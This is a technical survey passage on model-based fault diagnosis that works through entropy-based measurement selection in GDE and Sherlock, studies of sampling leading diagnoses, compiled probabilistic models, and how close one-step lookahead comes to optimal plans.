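De Kleer and Williams first apply the cost to four inverters in a row, A, B, C and D. The input a feeds A, whose output b feeds B, and so on through c and d to the final output e. If a = 1 and every inverter works, e should be 1. Each inverter fails with probability 0.01 unless stated otherwise. The table gives the costs printed in the paper.

| Quantity | Only a = 1 known | After e = 0 | After e = 0, if A fails with probability 0.025 |
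|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| c | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| d | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| e | 0.93 | – | – |

When only the input is known, every cost is close to 1, because the chain is probably working and any reading is likely to be correct. Measuring e is the best of these poor choices. A wrong value at b would prove that A is broken, while a wrong value at e would show only that at least one of the four is. But b would read wrong only 0.5% of the time, against 2% for e, and the higher chance of catching a fault outweighs the less specific result.

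For long chains, De Kleer and Williams's formula does not support their conclusion that the output of any such chain is the best next measurement when only the input is known. As more inverters are added, the probability that at least one is broken approaches 1, nearly every candidate becomes uncommitted about the output, and the gain falls toward zero. With a failure probability of 0.01, the gain is highest about 51 inverters from the input, where the chance of at least one fault is 40%. In a chain of several hundred, the gain from measuring the output would be almost zero.

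Suppose we measure e and it reads 0. The most likely explanation is that a single inverter is broken, and each of the four is equally likely to be the one. Measuring c tests whether the fault is in the first or second half of the chain, and its score of 0.31 (lower is better) is almost exactly the ideal for two outcomes. A technician would probably start in the middle too, without calculating entropy. Measuring b or d would separate one inverter from the other three. By symmetry, b and d should have equal scores, and the formula gives 0.44 for both, so the printed 0.45 for b is probably a rounding error. *Towards Better Response Times and Higher-Quality Queries in Interactive Knowledge Base Debugging* (2016), which applies the same criterion to finding errors in collections of logical statements, proves that an even split is the only optimum when a question has two possible answers.

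The last column shows what the probabilities add to the half-and-half rule. If A is two and a half times as likely to fail as the others, it accounts for nearly half of the suspicion by itself. Measuring b then splits the probability about 46 to 54, while the midpoint c splits it about 36 to 64. The best place to measure moves next to A. (The 2006 version labels this case e = 1, but the numbers only fit e = 0, as in the original.)

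If e had read 1 as it should, the costs of b, c and d would all be at least 0.998. Any fault would have to be canceled by a second one, and a search for such a pair would hardly ever succeed.

### The five-component circuit

The table below shows each stage of GDE's diagnosis in the example where A2 and M2 are both broken. It lists the printed cost of each unread quantity and the entropy of the candidates in nats, calculated from the shortcut probabilities.

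| Latest reading | Entropy | F | G | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| F = 10 | 1.27 | – | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| G = 12 | 0.94 | – | – | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| X = 6 | 0.33 | – | – | – | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Y = 4 | 0.83 | – | – | – | – | 0.141 |
| Z = 6 | 0.17 | – | – | – | – | – |

At the start, F and G are the best choices for the same reason that e was the best choice in the chain. Each depends on three components, while X, Y and Z each depend on only one.

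After F = 10, the leading diagnoses are [A1], [M1] and [M2]. All three predict Z = 6, so measuring Z would be nearly useless. Measuring G, X or Y would separate one of the diagnoses from the other two. G has a slightly lower expected entropy than X or Y, and most of the difference comes from readings that no diagnosis predicts. G also depends on A2 and M3, so measuring it has a better chance of revealing a fault in one of them. De Kleer and Williams attribute the difference to G's two predicted readings being more evenly balanced, but the balance is almost exactly two to one for all three measurements.

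Once G is known to be 12, X is the best next measurement because it separates [A1] from [M1], and an even split between these two contributes almost ln 2 nats. The expected gain is 0.72 nats for X, 0.06 for Y and 0.03 for Z. Y and Z should both read 6 under either leading candidate, and a different reading at either point would require at least two faults. The probability that Y reads 4 is about 1%.

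Some diagnosis programs use a simpler "split-in-half" rule, which divides the candidates into equal groups by number and ignores their probabilities. *Evaluating Active Learning Heuristics for Sequential Diagnosis* (2018) lists this rule and information gain as the two popular choices. Applied to the four minimal candidates, the rule would choose Y, which would have been the better choice for the fault in this example. Y = 4 would have eliminated [A1] and [M1] at once, and Z = 6 would then have identified [A2, M2] after two measurements instead of three. But when A1 or M1 alone is broken, which is far more common, Y reads 6 and the technician still does not know which one is broken.

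The printed cost of 0.141 for Z in the fifth row doesn't fit the formula. At that stage, [A2, M2] and [M2, M3] are as evenly balanced as [A1] and [M1] were two readings earlier, and the formula again gives 0.28. Z is the only quantity left to measure, so the error doesn't affect the choice.

### Good enough measurements

Even this formula takes time to evaluate at every point in a device with many places to measure. De Kleer and Williams suggest that the program take the first reasonable measurement whose cost is "less than 1 − log .5 = .7", on the grounds that it splits the candidates in half on average. This sentence appears in both the 1987 and 2006 versions, and it does not agree with the rest of the paper. In natural logarithms, 1 − ln 0.5 is 1.69, while an even split has a cost of 1 − ln 2, about 0.31.

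The 0.7 may be ln 2 = 0.693, which is the gain from an even split, not its cost. Or it may come from using base-10 logarithms, since 1 − log₁₀ 2 is 0.699. Either way, a program that used 0.7 with GDE's costs would be far less selective than intended. It would accept any measurement with a gain above 0.3 nats, which a split of about 9% to 91% provides. It would choose b in the chain of inverters after e = 0 if it evaluated b first.

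Correcting the threshold to 0.31 would not quite work, because candidates in U slightly reduce the gain. The best available measurement, the midpoint of the chain, has an unrounded cost of 0.314, compared with 0.307 for a perfect split, so a program that applied the threshold strictly would reject it. A practical threshold has to be somewhat higher, and how much higher depends on how imperfect a split one will accept.

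### When to stop

Entropy also falls as diagnosis proceeds, but GDE's suggested stopping rule uses the probability of the leading candidate. With the threshold of 0.9, this rule would stop after measuring X = 6 at the wrong diagnosis, [A1].

Looking at the remaining scores would not have helped. The best measurement left is Y, with a score of 0.90 and an expected gain of only 0.10 nats. Y has about a 2% chance of reading 4, the reading that would overturn the diagnosis. Rules based on averages tend to rank such a check low, which is usually correct if the failure probabilities are right.

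With a threshold of 0.95, the program would have gone on to read Y and then Z, and stopped at the right answer, [A2, M2], at 0.970. But this depends on the shortcut described in the previous section. With the full rule for uncommitted candidates, [A1] reaches 0.996 after X = 6, so the program would stop at the wrong answer even with a threshold of 0.99. With the shortcut, however, no candidate in this example gets above 0.970, so a program with a threshold of 0.99 would run out of things to measure before reaching it.

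Siddiqi and Huang use a stricter goal that doesn't require choosing a number. Their program keeps measuring until some set of components is certainly faulty and the others could all be healthy. In the example, A1 is not certainly faulty after X = 6, so the program continues. After Y = 4, M2 is certainly faulty, but M2 alone cannot explain G = 12. After Z = 6, A2 and M2 are both certainly faulty and the others could all be healthy, so the program stops at the right diagnosis. This goal requires measuring Y every time the program reaches X = 6, including the 98% of cases in which A1 is broken and the reading only confirms it. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on its cost compared with that of replacing the wrong part.

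### Where the idea came from

The use of entropy to choose observations is older than model-based diagnosis. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley introduced a measure of the information provided by an experiment, derived from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The measure requires a prior probability distribution over whatever is unknown. Lindley applied it to problems in which the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". As *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* explains, he proposed that the value of an experiment's result is the negative entropy of the updated probabilities, and that the best experiment is the one with the highest average value. GDE uses the same criterion, with the set of broken components as the unknown and a meter reading as the experiment.

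Lindley's distinction between knowledge and decisions also explains a limitation of GDE. Entropy doesn't account for the repair each candidate requires, so a measurement that separates two faults with the same repair can score as high as one that separates a fault with a cheap repair from one with an expensive repair.

De Kleer and Williams cite Moshe Ben-Bassat's *Myopic Policies in Sequential Classification* (1978) for the minimum entropy method and do not cite Lindley. "Myopic" here means looking only one step ahead. Ben-Bassat worked at a medical school's center for the critically ill and helped develop MEDAS, the emergency-room program mentioned in the previous section. His paper compares several rules for choosing the next feature to observe when sorting a case into one of a finite number of classes. Its main finding is that no rule was consistently better than the others.

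"Diagnosing Multiple Faults" says that GDE uses minimum entropy because it is the best evaluation function that can be computed efficiently. Ben-Bassat's results support that choice only weakly, since they suggest that other one-step rules might have done about as well. His results may not carry over to circuits, however, because he studied two-valued features that are independent once the class is known, and circuit readings often depend on each other even when the faulty components are known. For example, if M1 and A1 are both broken, the model does not fix X, but the value read at X determines the output of any other working component that uses X.

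De Kleer and Williams discuss two other fault-finding programs of the time, IN-ATE and FIS, that also used entropy to propose measurements in electronic equipment. IN-ATE used rules supplied by experts to predict only whether a reading would be "good" or "bad", and FIS passed rough values such as high, normal and low through a circuit. Both therefore had to estimate the probabilities of the readings. An earlier program, SOPHIE, assumed a single fault and used an improvised method of splitting the suspects in half. GDE contributed a way to calculate p(v) and p(U) directly from the model and the failure probabilities for any quantity in the circuit, including those no expert had written a rule about.

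Lindley's measure is still widely used in statistics, usually under the name expected information gain. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats it as the standard objective, and Rainforth and colleagues call it the most common objective and typically the best-performing one. They also describe the cycle that GDE follows: choosing the observation with the highest expected gain, making it, updating the probabilities and repeating. They warn that the cycle's success depends on how well the model matches the process that produces the data. GDE's model includes the assumption that a broken component is equally likely to output any of its m values, which affects both the ranking of candidates and the estimated value of every measurement.

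## Fault modes and working with only the leading diagnoses

GDE ranks diagnoses and chooses the next measurement by summing probabilities over all the candidates that fit the readings. With n components there can be up to 2ⁿ of these candidates, which is more than 10¹²⁰ for a circuit of 400 gates, so no program can compute the ranking by listing them. The minimal candidates describe this set compactly, but calculating the probability that a wire reads 1 still requires going through individual candidates.

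Practical programs therefore work with a small set of the most probable candidates, the leading diagnoses. This is reasonable if a few candidates account for most of the probability and if leaving out the rest rarely changes which measurement looks best.

### Behavioral modes

In 1989, de Kleer and Williams's *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* extended GDE into a program called Sherlock. Each component in Sherlock has several behavioral modes, or named ways it can behave. GDE in effect has only two, "good" and "faulty", and it allowed the absurd diagnoses in Struss's car example because it left "faulty" undefined.

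A digital inverter in Sherlock has four modes: good, stuck at 1, stuck at 0 and unknown. It is in exactly one of them, so their probabilities add up to 1. A candidate now assigns a mode to every component, and its prior probability is the product of those modes' probabilities. Bayes' rule works as before, including the factor of 1/m when a candidate predicts no value for a reading. For a wire that carries 0 or 1, m is 2.

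The unknown mode covers faults that nobody listed. It has no model, so it predicts nothing and no reading can contradict it. It usually has a low prior probability. Suppose a chain of three inverters should turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, but the last inverter has failed and passes its input through unchanged. The chain then turns 0 into 0 and 1 into 1. No combination of good and stuck inverters does that, because even one stuck inverter makes the final output constant. A program with only the good and stuck modes would have no candidates left. In Sherlock, the three candidates with one inverter in the unknown mode would become the most probable, and the program could keep measuring to find out which inverter is faulty.

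De Kleer and Williams report that Struss opposed both the unknown mode and the use of probabilities, and preferred to bring in fault models only when the reasoning required them.

Fault modes enlarge the search. If each of n components has k modes, there are kⁿ candidates, so a circuit of 400 gates with four modes each has more than 10²⁴⁰. De Kleer and Williams tested Sherlock on circuits of that size. Fault modes also make minimal candidates of little use, because their supersets need not be consistent. For example, adding "C is stuck at 1" to a consistent candidate may contradict a reading of 0.

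### Best-first search

Sherlock uses best-first search to generate candidates in decreasing order of probability. It starts with every component in its most probable mode, then changes components to their next most probable modes, always continuing from the most probable candidate it has not yet examined. Each change can only lower the product of the mode probabilities, so no later candidate can have a higher prior.

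Some of these candidates will contradict the readings, and Sherlock does not know in advance which. It therefore alternates between proposing candidates and checking them:

1. Take the most probable unexamined candidate that contains no known conflict, using its prior probability as an estimate.
2. Work out what the candidate predicts and compare this with the readings.
3. If they disagree, record the modes responsible as a new conflict and drop the candidate.
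4. If they agree, multiply the estimate by 1/m for every reading that the candidate did not predict.
5. Stop if there are enough leading diagnoses and no unexamined candidate could overtake them. Otherwise return to step 1.

The test in step 5 works because a likelihood is never above 1, so a candidate's probability after checking, before division by the common denominator in Bayes' rule, cannot exceed its prior. De Kleer and Williams state that the search finds the same leading diagnoses as a program that examines every candidate.

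Sherlock limits its set of leading diagnoses in three ways. It usually keeps at most five, plus any that tie with the fifth. It ignores candidates less than 1/100 as probable as the best one. It can stop searching once the diagnoses it has found hold 75% of the total probability. A new reading can bring in candidates that were previously too improbable.

Other programs also use best-first search, often with the tree of conflicts that Reiter proposed in 1987. They normally rebuild the tree from scratch after each measurement. Reiter had asked whether a program could reuse the existing tree, and *DynamicHS* (Rodler, 2020) presents a method that does. On 20 real problems from knowledge-based systems, the method found the same diagnoses as the ordinary one and was faster in 96% of the sessions, with a median time saving of 52%, but it needs more memory.

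### Three inverters

De Kleer and Williams demonstrate Sherlock on three inverters, A, B and C, connected in series. The input I feeds A, A's output X feeds B, B's output Y feeds C, and C's output is O. With I = 0, the correct values are X = 1, Y = 0 and O = 1. Each inverter is good with probability 0.99. A and B usually fail by sticking at 1, while C, which has a different design, usually fails by sticking at 0. The usual fault has probability 0.008, and the other stuck mode and the unknown mode have probability 0.001 each.

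The output is O = 0. The table lists the ten most probable of the 64 candidates, ordered by prior probability. For those not ruled out, it gives the posterior probability and the values of X and Y they now imply.

| A | B | C | Prior | Predicted O | Posterior | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | good | 0.970 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| stuck at 1 | good | good | 0.0078 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
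| good | stuck at 1 | good | 0.0078 | 0 | 0.432 | 1 | 1 |
| good | good | stuck at 0 | 0.0078 | 0 | 0.432 | 1 | 0 |
| stuck at 0 | good | good | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.054 | 0 | 1 |
| good | stuck at 0 | good | 0.0010 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| good | good | stuck at 1 | 0.0010 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| unknown | good | good | 0.0010 | none | 0.027 | 0 | 1 |
| good | unknown | good | 0.0010 | none | 0.027 | 1 | 1 |
| good | good | unknown | 0.0010 | none | 0.027 | 1 | 0 |

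The next candidates combine two usual faults. Their prior of 0.00006 is less than 1/100 of 0.0078, so the search can stop here. The six survivors hold 98.6% of the total probability. There are six because the last three tie for fourth place. Under a literal reading of the 75% limit, Sherlock could have stopped after the first two, which hold 85%, but de Kleer and Williams list all six.

A is now unlikely to be broken, with a probability of about 8%. Its usual fault makes it output 1, which is the correct output here, so that fault cannot explain the wrong reading. If we modeled only correct behavior and kept the same prior fault probability of 0.01 for each inverter, the probability that A is broken would be about a third.

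This changes which measurement is best. Without fault modes, X and Y would be equally useful, each scoring about 0.37 on GDE's scale, where lower is better. With fault modes, Y scores 0.31 and X scores 0.72. Measuring Y separates the two leading diagnoses, and its two possible readings are nearly equally likely, at 54% and 46%. X would probably read 1 under either diagnosis. If Y reads 0, C must be broken. If it reads 1, the probability that B is stuck at 1 rises to 80%.

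Sherlock can also recommend a different input. With I = 1, the correct output is O = 0, and all six diagnoses are consistent with that reading. Observing it would still be informative, because the three diagnoses with a stuck inverter predict O = 0, whereas an unknown fault gives it a probability of only one half. The probability of each diagnosis with an unknown mode would fall from 0.027 to 0.014, and that of each of the leading two would rise from 0.432 to 0.450. This measurement has a score of 0.89, where lower is better, so reading Y with the original input remains the preferred choice.

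Someone who only wants to replace the broken part does not need to know how it broke. Sherlock lets the user specify which fault modes need not be told apart, then calculates the entropy over groups of diagnoses instead of single ones. It still predicts readings separately for each diagnosis in a group, since a stuck inverter and one with an unknown fault lead to different predictions.

### What a small set can miss

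Before O is known, the candidate in which everything works has a probability of 0.97 and is the only leading diagnosis. It predicts every reading with certainty, so Sherlock gives X, Y and O a cost of 1, which means that measuring any of them would be useless. Over all 64 candidates, the costs are about 0.99, 0.95 and 0.91, so O is the best choice. Sherlock misses these differences because they come entirely from candidates that the limits exclude.

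The effect can be more serious in the five-component circuit of the earlier sections, where A2 and M2 are broken. After X = 6, [A1] has a probability of 0.942, which satisfies the 75% limit by itself. A program that applied the limit literally would keep only [A1] and have no reason to measure Y, the reading that would prove [A1] wrong. If it also normalized the probabilities over its leading diagnoses, as in the printed figures for the inverters, [A1] would appear certain. Raising the stopping threshold to 0.95 would then make no difference, although it would have led to the right answer with the full list. Each of the double faults has 1/99 of the probability of [A1], so the 1/100 limit would narrowly have kept them.

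A sample can also reverse the ranking of two measurements. *Random vs. Best-First* (Rodler, 2022) gives an example in which four diagnoses have probabilities of 0.37, 0.175, 0.175 and 0.28. One measurement splits them 55 to 45 and another 72 to 28, so the first is better. If the sample omits the most probable diagnosis, the first measurement seems to split the rest 28 to 72 and the second 56 to 44, so the program chooses the worse one.

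Best-first search would not omit that diagnosis, but it produces an unrepresentative sample, which Rodler compares to predicting an election by polling only university professors. Statisticians normally recommend a random sample. To test this advice for diagnosis, he extended an earlier study, Rodler and Elichanova (2020), *Do We Really Sample Right in Model-Based Diagnosis?*, with experiments on eight faulty knowledge bases. A knowledge base is a collection of logical statements about some subject. Here the statements are the components, and a measurement means asking an expert whether a further statement should be true. The knowledge bases had between 50 and 33,203 statements and between 7 and 1,782 minimal diagnoses, few enough that he could compute them all and check the samples against the complete set.

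Rodler compared samples of 2, 6, 10, 20 or 50 diagnoses, choosing the most probable, the least probable or random ones, and also tested a faster approximate version of each method. In the first experiment he compared estimates from the samples with the true values for up to 50 measurements per case. The most probable diagnoses gave the best estimates of how likely each answer was. With samples of six, their median correlation was 0.93, against 0.60 for the worst type of sample. A few diagnoses often held most of the probability, so a sample that included them was more accurate than a representative one. Random samples were generally better at estimating what fraction of the diagnoses an answer would eliminate.

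The second experiment counted the measurements needed to find the fault, which is what matters to the user. Rodler tested four rules for choosing the measurement, with ten sessions for each combination of rule, sample type, sample size and knowledge base, or 9,600 in all. The table gives the ranks of two of the six sample types, where 1 means the fewest measurements.

| Sessions | Most probable first | Random |
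|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 4 |
| Information gain | 1 | 5 |
| Split-in-half | 1 | 4 |
| Risk optimization | 4 | 1 |
| Most probable singleton | 6 | 3 |
| 2 diagnoses | 1 | 5 |
| 6 diagnoses | 1 | 2 |
| 10 diagnoses | 4 | 1 |
| 20 diagnoses | 5 | 4 |
| 50 diagnoses | 4 | 2 |

Risk optimization combines information gain and split-in-half. The "most probable singleton" rule selects the measurement whose result is most likely to eliminate as many diagnoses as possible at once. With that rule and samples of 50 diagnoses, finding the fault in one knowledge base took 58 measurements when the samples contained the most probable diagnoses and 25 when they were random.

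These results are reassuring for a program like Sherlock, which uses information gain and about five diagnoses. They don't show how large the advantage is, because the ranks only reflect how often one type of sample did better than another. Rodler describes the true fault in each session as "randomly selected" from the minimal diagnoses. If each was equally likely to be chosen, the failure probabilities carried no information about the true fault, and the most probable diagnoses did well anyway. The experiments also cover only minimal diagnoses and yes/no measurements, in problems small enough to solve completely.

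Larger samples gave better estimates but did not reliably reduce the number of measurements. Rodler suggests that one-step lookahead is so approximate that more accurate inputs may not help it much. By contrast, Siddiqi and Huang cite a 1992 paper by de Kleer in which focusing on fewer diagnoses generally increased the average number of measurements.

### Probabilities without a list of candidates

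Siddiqi and Huang avoid choosing a sample. They translate the circuit and its failure probabilities into a single logical formula, then compile it into d-DNNF (deterministic decomposable negation normal form), a nested expression of ANDs and ORs with two restrictions. Parts joined by an AND share no variables, so their probabilities can be multiplied, and parts joined by an OR can never be true together, so their probabilities can be added.

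If an inverter works with probability 0.9 and outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability when broken, an input of 1 gives an output of 0 with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The first term is the probability that the inverter works, and the second is the probability that it is broken but happens to output 0. Once a circuit has been compiled into an expression, one pass up through the expression and one pass down give the exact posterior probability of every wire's value and every component's failure. The time this takes is proportional to the size of the expression, regardless of how many candidate diagnoses it represents.

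These probabilities do not include the entropy of the diagnoses, so Siddiqi and Huang tried the two rules from the previous section: measuring the most uncertain wire, or first picking the component most likely to be faulty. They compared both rules with measuring wires in random order on ISCAS-85, a set of ten digital circuits with 160 to 3,512 gates that has been a benchmark since 1985. The table shows the average number of measurements for the four circuits they could compile whole.

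| Circuit | Gates | Faults | Random order | Most uncertain wire | Likeliest component first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c432 | 160 | 1 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 6.7 |
| c432 | 160 | 5 | 117.8 | 68.4 | 9.4 |
| c499 | 202 | 1 | 109.6 | 58.1 | 6.5 |
| c499 | 202 | 5 | 150.0 | 95.8 | 7.2 |
| c880 | 383 | 1 | 221.0 | 26.8 | 10.8 |
| c880 | 383 | 5 | 306.4 | 79.0 | 15.8 |
| c1355 | 546 | 1 | 327.2 | 82.6 | 34.1 |
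| c1355 | 546 | 5 | 437.4 | 203.9 | 19.3 |

When Siddiqi and Huang removed all diagnoses with more faults than the circuit really had, the average number of measurements the uncertain-wire rule needed for a single fault in c432 fell from 42.0 to 3.7. The other rule needed 4.3 with the same diagnoses removed. For five faults, the uncertain-wire rule still needed 33.8, compared with 9.1 for the other rule. A technician would not normally know the number of faults in advance, so the other rule is more useful because it does well without that information.

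The failure probabilities used in the experiments probably made the uncertain-wire rule look worse than it would in practice. Every gate had a prior failure probability of 0.1, so the expected number of faults was about 16 in c432 and 55 in c1355, while the actual number was one, two or five. With these priors, the chance that exactly one of 160 gates is broken is less than one in a million. Much of the uncertainty about each wire therefore came from diagnoses with far too many faults. Exact calculation could not correct this, because the priors themselves were unrealistic.

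Siddiqi and Huang also ran a tutorial version of GDE that computes all minimal diagnoses. It could not solve any ISCAS-85 circuit, so they gave it pieces of 13 to 17 gates. GDE and their own program needed about the same number of measurements. For single faults, however, GDE's average time rose from 2 seconds with 13 gates to 2,876 seconds with 17, while theirs stayed at about 0.01 seconds. This shows how fast the work grows when a program computes every minimal diagnosis, but it isn't a fair comparison with Sherlock, which would have stopped after a few diagnoses.

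Compilation can also fail, because the expression can become too large to build. To handle larger circuits, Siddiqi and Huang treat a group of gates as a single component if all its signals leave through one gate, and look inside the group only if it turns out to be faulty. Where a gate feeds several groups, they give each group its own copy of that gate in the model. With both techniques, the program solved every test case for c1908, c2670 and c5315, but only 164 of 300 for c3540 and 157 of 300 for c7552. It never solved c6288, in which 1,456 of the 2,416 gates do not fit into any larger group.

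Grouping can also increase the number of measurements, because the program has to measure the inputs of a suspect group. For single faults, using groups without copies raised the average from 6.7 to 15.4 in c432, but lowered it from 34.1 to 9.3 in c1355, where the program could narrow the search to a small part of the circuit more quickly.

### Judging a ranking

Counting measurements does not show whether a program's final ranking is good. In *Assessing Diagnosis Algorithms* (2025), which reports no new experiments, Pill and de Kleer argue that the quality of a ranking is surprisingly hard to score. One method is to break a component in a simulation and check whether the program names it, but the score can mislead unless the test cases are weighted by the failure probabilities. Suppose four components account for 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 88.9% of all failures. A program that recognizes only the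 three rarer faults would score 75% if the test included each fault equally often, but it would be right only 11% of the time in use.

Readings also may not separate the possible faults. If ten buffers in a row should pass on a 0 and the last one outputs 1, any of the ten may be broken. The best a program can do is report all ten as equally likely, but earlier diagnosis competitions would have given this answer a low score. They gave 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0.4 for a wrong single fault in a system of ten components, so the ideal answer would get 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. Pill and de Kleer say that competitors' scores were much lower than expected for this reason, and that the organizers noticed only after they had set the rules. Pill, Jung and colleagues have since revived the competition with three new benchmarks based on industrial problems (*The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks*,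 2025).

Pill and de Kleer prefer to judge a ranking by the cost of acting on it. If three components have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being the single fault, and each costs one unit to replace, a technician who replaces them in that order until the device works will spend 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5 units on average. The reverse order would cost 2.5. Small errors in the probabilities don't raise the cost as long as the order stays the same, but omitting the true diagnosis can be expensive. A score that adds up the errors in the probabilities does not distinguish between these two kinds of mistake, so it is a poor test for programs that keep only the leading diagnoses.

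Researchers who look for software faults use a similar measure, the effort a programmer wastes on correct code before reaching the error. In the proceedings edited by Quinones-Grueiro, Biswas and Pill (2025), *36th International Conference on Principles of Diagnosis and Resilient Systems (DX 2025)*, Schleich and Wotawa combine a statistical ranking of suspicious code with program slicing, which narrows the search to code that could have affected the wrong result. Across 22 example programs, the combination reduced wasted effort by about 5 to 15% on average.

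## How good one-step choice is, and what changes when measurements cost different amounts

GDE and Sherlock choose each measurement as if it were the last. A full plan instead specifies the first measurement, the next one after each possible result, and so on until every path ends in a diagnosis. The best plan has the lowest expected number of measurements, or the lowest expected cost if measurements differ in cost.

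The five-component circuit is small enough to find the best plan by hand. After F = 10 and G = 12, suppose only the four minimal candidates matter. [A1] and [M1] then have a probability of 0.495 each, and [A2, M2] and [M2, M3] have 0.005 each. One plan is:

1. Measure X. If it reads 4, the diagnosis is [M1].
2. If X reads 6, measure Y. If Y reads 6, the diagnosis is [A1].
3. If Y reads 4, measure Z. A reading of 6 means [A2, M2], and 8 means [M2, M3].

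This plan takes 0.495 × 1 + 0.495 × 2 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.515 measurements on average. The best plan that starts with Y takes 2, and the best that starts with Z takes 2.495. One-step lookahead also chooses X and then Y, so in this case it finds the best plan without comparing whole plans.

### Why programs don't compute the best plan

Hyafil and Rivest proved in *Constructing optimal binary decision trees is NP-complete* (1976) that the general problem is hard even if all candidates are equally likely and all measurements are yes/no tests of equal cost. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and such an algorithm could also be used to solve a large class of other problems that seem equally hard.

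Their result applies when exactly one fault is present. Pattipati, Patterson-Hine and Iverson (1997), in *Multiple Fault Isolation in Redundant Systems*, describe diagnosing several simultaneous faults as much harder still, with computing time that grows faster than exponentially. For single faults, they combined entropy with a search through partial plans to find plans close to the best. They report that this method took an hour and a half on a 1990s workstation to produce a troubleshooting plan for a model of the space shuttle's main propulsion system with 7,000 possible faults and about as many test points.

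The shuttle model was a graph of how failures spread through the system. A program can use such a graph to compute in advance a table of which faults each test detects. GDE instead has to reason from the circuit to find what each candidate predicts. Rodler, Schmid and Schekotihin (2017), in *A Generally Applicable, Highly Scalable Measurement Computation and Optimization Approach*, say this is why looking even a few steps ahead takes too much computation in model-based diagnosis, since each further step multiplies the amount of reasoning.

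### How close one step comes

In their 1992 paper "One Step Lookahead is Pretty Good", De Kleer, Olivier Raiman and Mark Shirley compared one-step lookahead with the best plan for single faults in the ISCAS-85 circuits. Siddiqi and Huang report that its measurement costs were close to those of optimal plans. Much earlier, Gorry and Barnett had found that considering one test at a time worked well in medical diagnosis programs, according to Kalagnanam and Henrion's *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013), first presented in 1988. They took this approach because a full strategy needed too many numbers.

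The 1992 result is good evidence about one-step choice for single faults in digital circuits, where there are at most as many candidates as components. It provides little evidence about multiple faults, where the best plan is rarely known and so one-step choice can't be compared with it.

*A Model-Based Active Testing Approach to Sequential Diagnosis* (Feldman, Provan and van Gemund, 2010) reports that Pattipati and Alexandridis proved in 1990 that one-step lookahead is optimal "under certain conditions", such as equal test costs and equal prior probabilities. Those two conditions cannot be sufficient, because Hyafil and Rivest's problem satisfies both and is still hard. The range of available tests must matter too. If a technician could test any group of candidates, halving them each time would be the best plan for equally likely candidates.

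A small example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Take eight equally likely candidates, numbered 1 to 8, and five tests of equal cost. Each test tells whether the true candidate is in a particular set:

- {1, 2, 3, 4}
- {1, 2, 3}
- {4, 5}
- {1, 6}
- {2, 7}

One-step lookahead starts with {1, 2, 3, 4}, which splits the candidates evenly and gains one bit. But every other test then splits the remaining four candidates one to three at best, and the whole diagnosis takes 3.25 tests on average. Starting with {1, 2, 3} gains only 0.95 bits, but it leaves groups that the other tests can split more evenly, and the average falls to 3.125. Looking only one step ahead therefore takes 4% more tests on average.

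### When no single reading helps

One-step lookahead can do worse when the technician doesn't need to know exactly which candidate is true. Suppose a device contains two circuit boards, each equally likely to be version 0 or version 1, and it fails if the versions differ. The candidates are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with a probability of 1/4 each. The technician only wants to know whether the versions match, so the initial uncertainty is one bit. The technician can read the version of either board, or run a test that passes only if both boards are version 0.

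Reading one board gives no information about whether the two match, because the other board is still equally likely to match it or not. The test for 00 passes with probability 1/4, and a pass settles the question. If it fails, the candidates 01, 10 and 11 remain, and the probability of a match is 1/3, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The test therefore reduces the expected uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.69 bits, a gain of 0.31 bits, so one-step lookahead chooses it.

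After a failed test, the technician still has to read the boards. If the first board is version 0, the candidate must be 01. In the other two of the three cases, the technician must read the second board too. Starting with the test therefore takes an average of 1 + 0.75 × (1 + 2/3) = 2.25 measurements, while reading both boards from the start always takes 2.

GDE's usual rule would have avoided this mistake. It calculates entropy over all four candidates, so reading a board gains one bit and the test for 00 gains only 0.81 bits. The mistake comes from calculating entropy over groups of candidates, which Sherlock allows when a user doesn't need to tell certain faults apart.

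The loss can be much larger in bigger problems. For example, the task might be to find out whether ten unknown binary digits contain an even number of 1s, either by reading digits one at a time or by testing whether they match one of the 1,024 possible combinations. Reading all ten digits always gives the answer. But reading any single digit first reveals nothing about the answer, so one-step lookahead would start by testing one combination, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. After a negative result, it would test another.

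### Guarantees for one-step rules

In work published from 2010 onward, Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause identified a general condition, adaptive submodularity, that limits how far one-step choices can fall behind the best plan. It applies to a measure of progress, such as how much of the initial probability the readings have eliminated so far. It requires that the amount each measurement is expected to add to this progress never grows as other readings come in. A companion condition, adaptive monotonicity, requires that this expected amount is never negative. If both hold, the expected progress from k one-step choices is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that from the best plan with k measurements.

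Information gain does not meet the first condition. In the five-component circuit, the expected gain from measuring Z is 0.03 nats after G = 12. It rises to 0.72 nats after Y = 4, when Z can separate the two leading diagnoses. In the two-board example, the gain from reading the second board rises from zero to one bit after reading the first.

Eliminated probability satisfies the condition, at least when every candidate predicts every reading. Suppose a wire carries 0 or 1. Among the remaining candidates, those that predict 0 have initial probabilities that add up to a, and those that predict 1 have initial probabilities that add up to b. A reading of 0 now has probability a/(a + b) and eliminates candidates with total initial probability b, while a reading of 1 has probability b/(a + b) and eliminates a. The expected amount eliminated is 2ab/(a + b), which can only fall as further readings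 reduce a or b.

For yes/no measurements of equal cost, maximizing this quantity means choosing the most even split. Maximizing information gain does too, so GDE's rule has the same guarantee in such devices, even though entropy itself does not meet the condition. The argument does not hold for measured quantities with many values or for candidates that predict no value.

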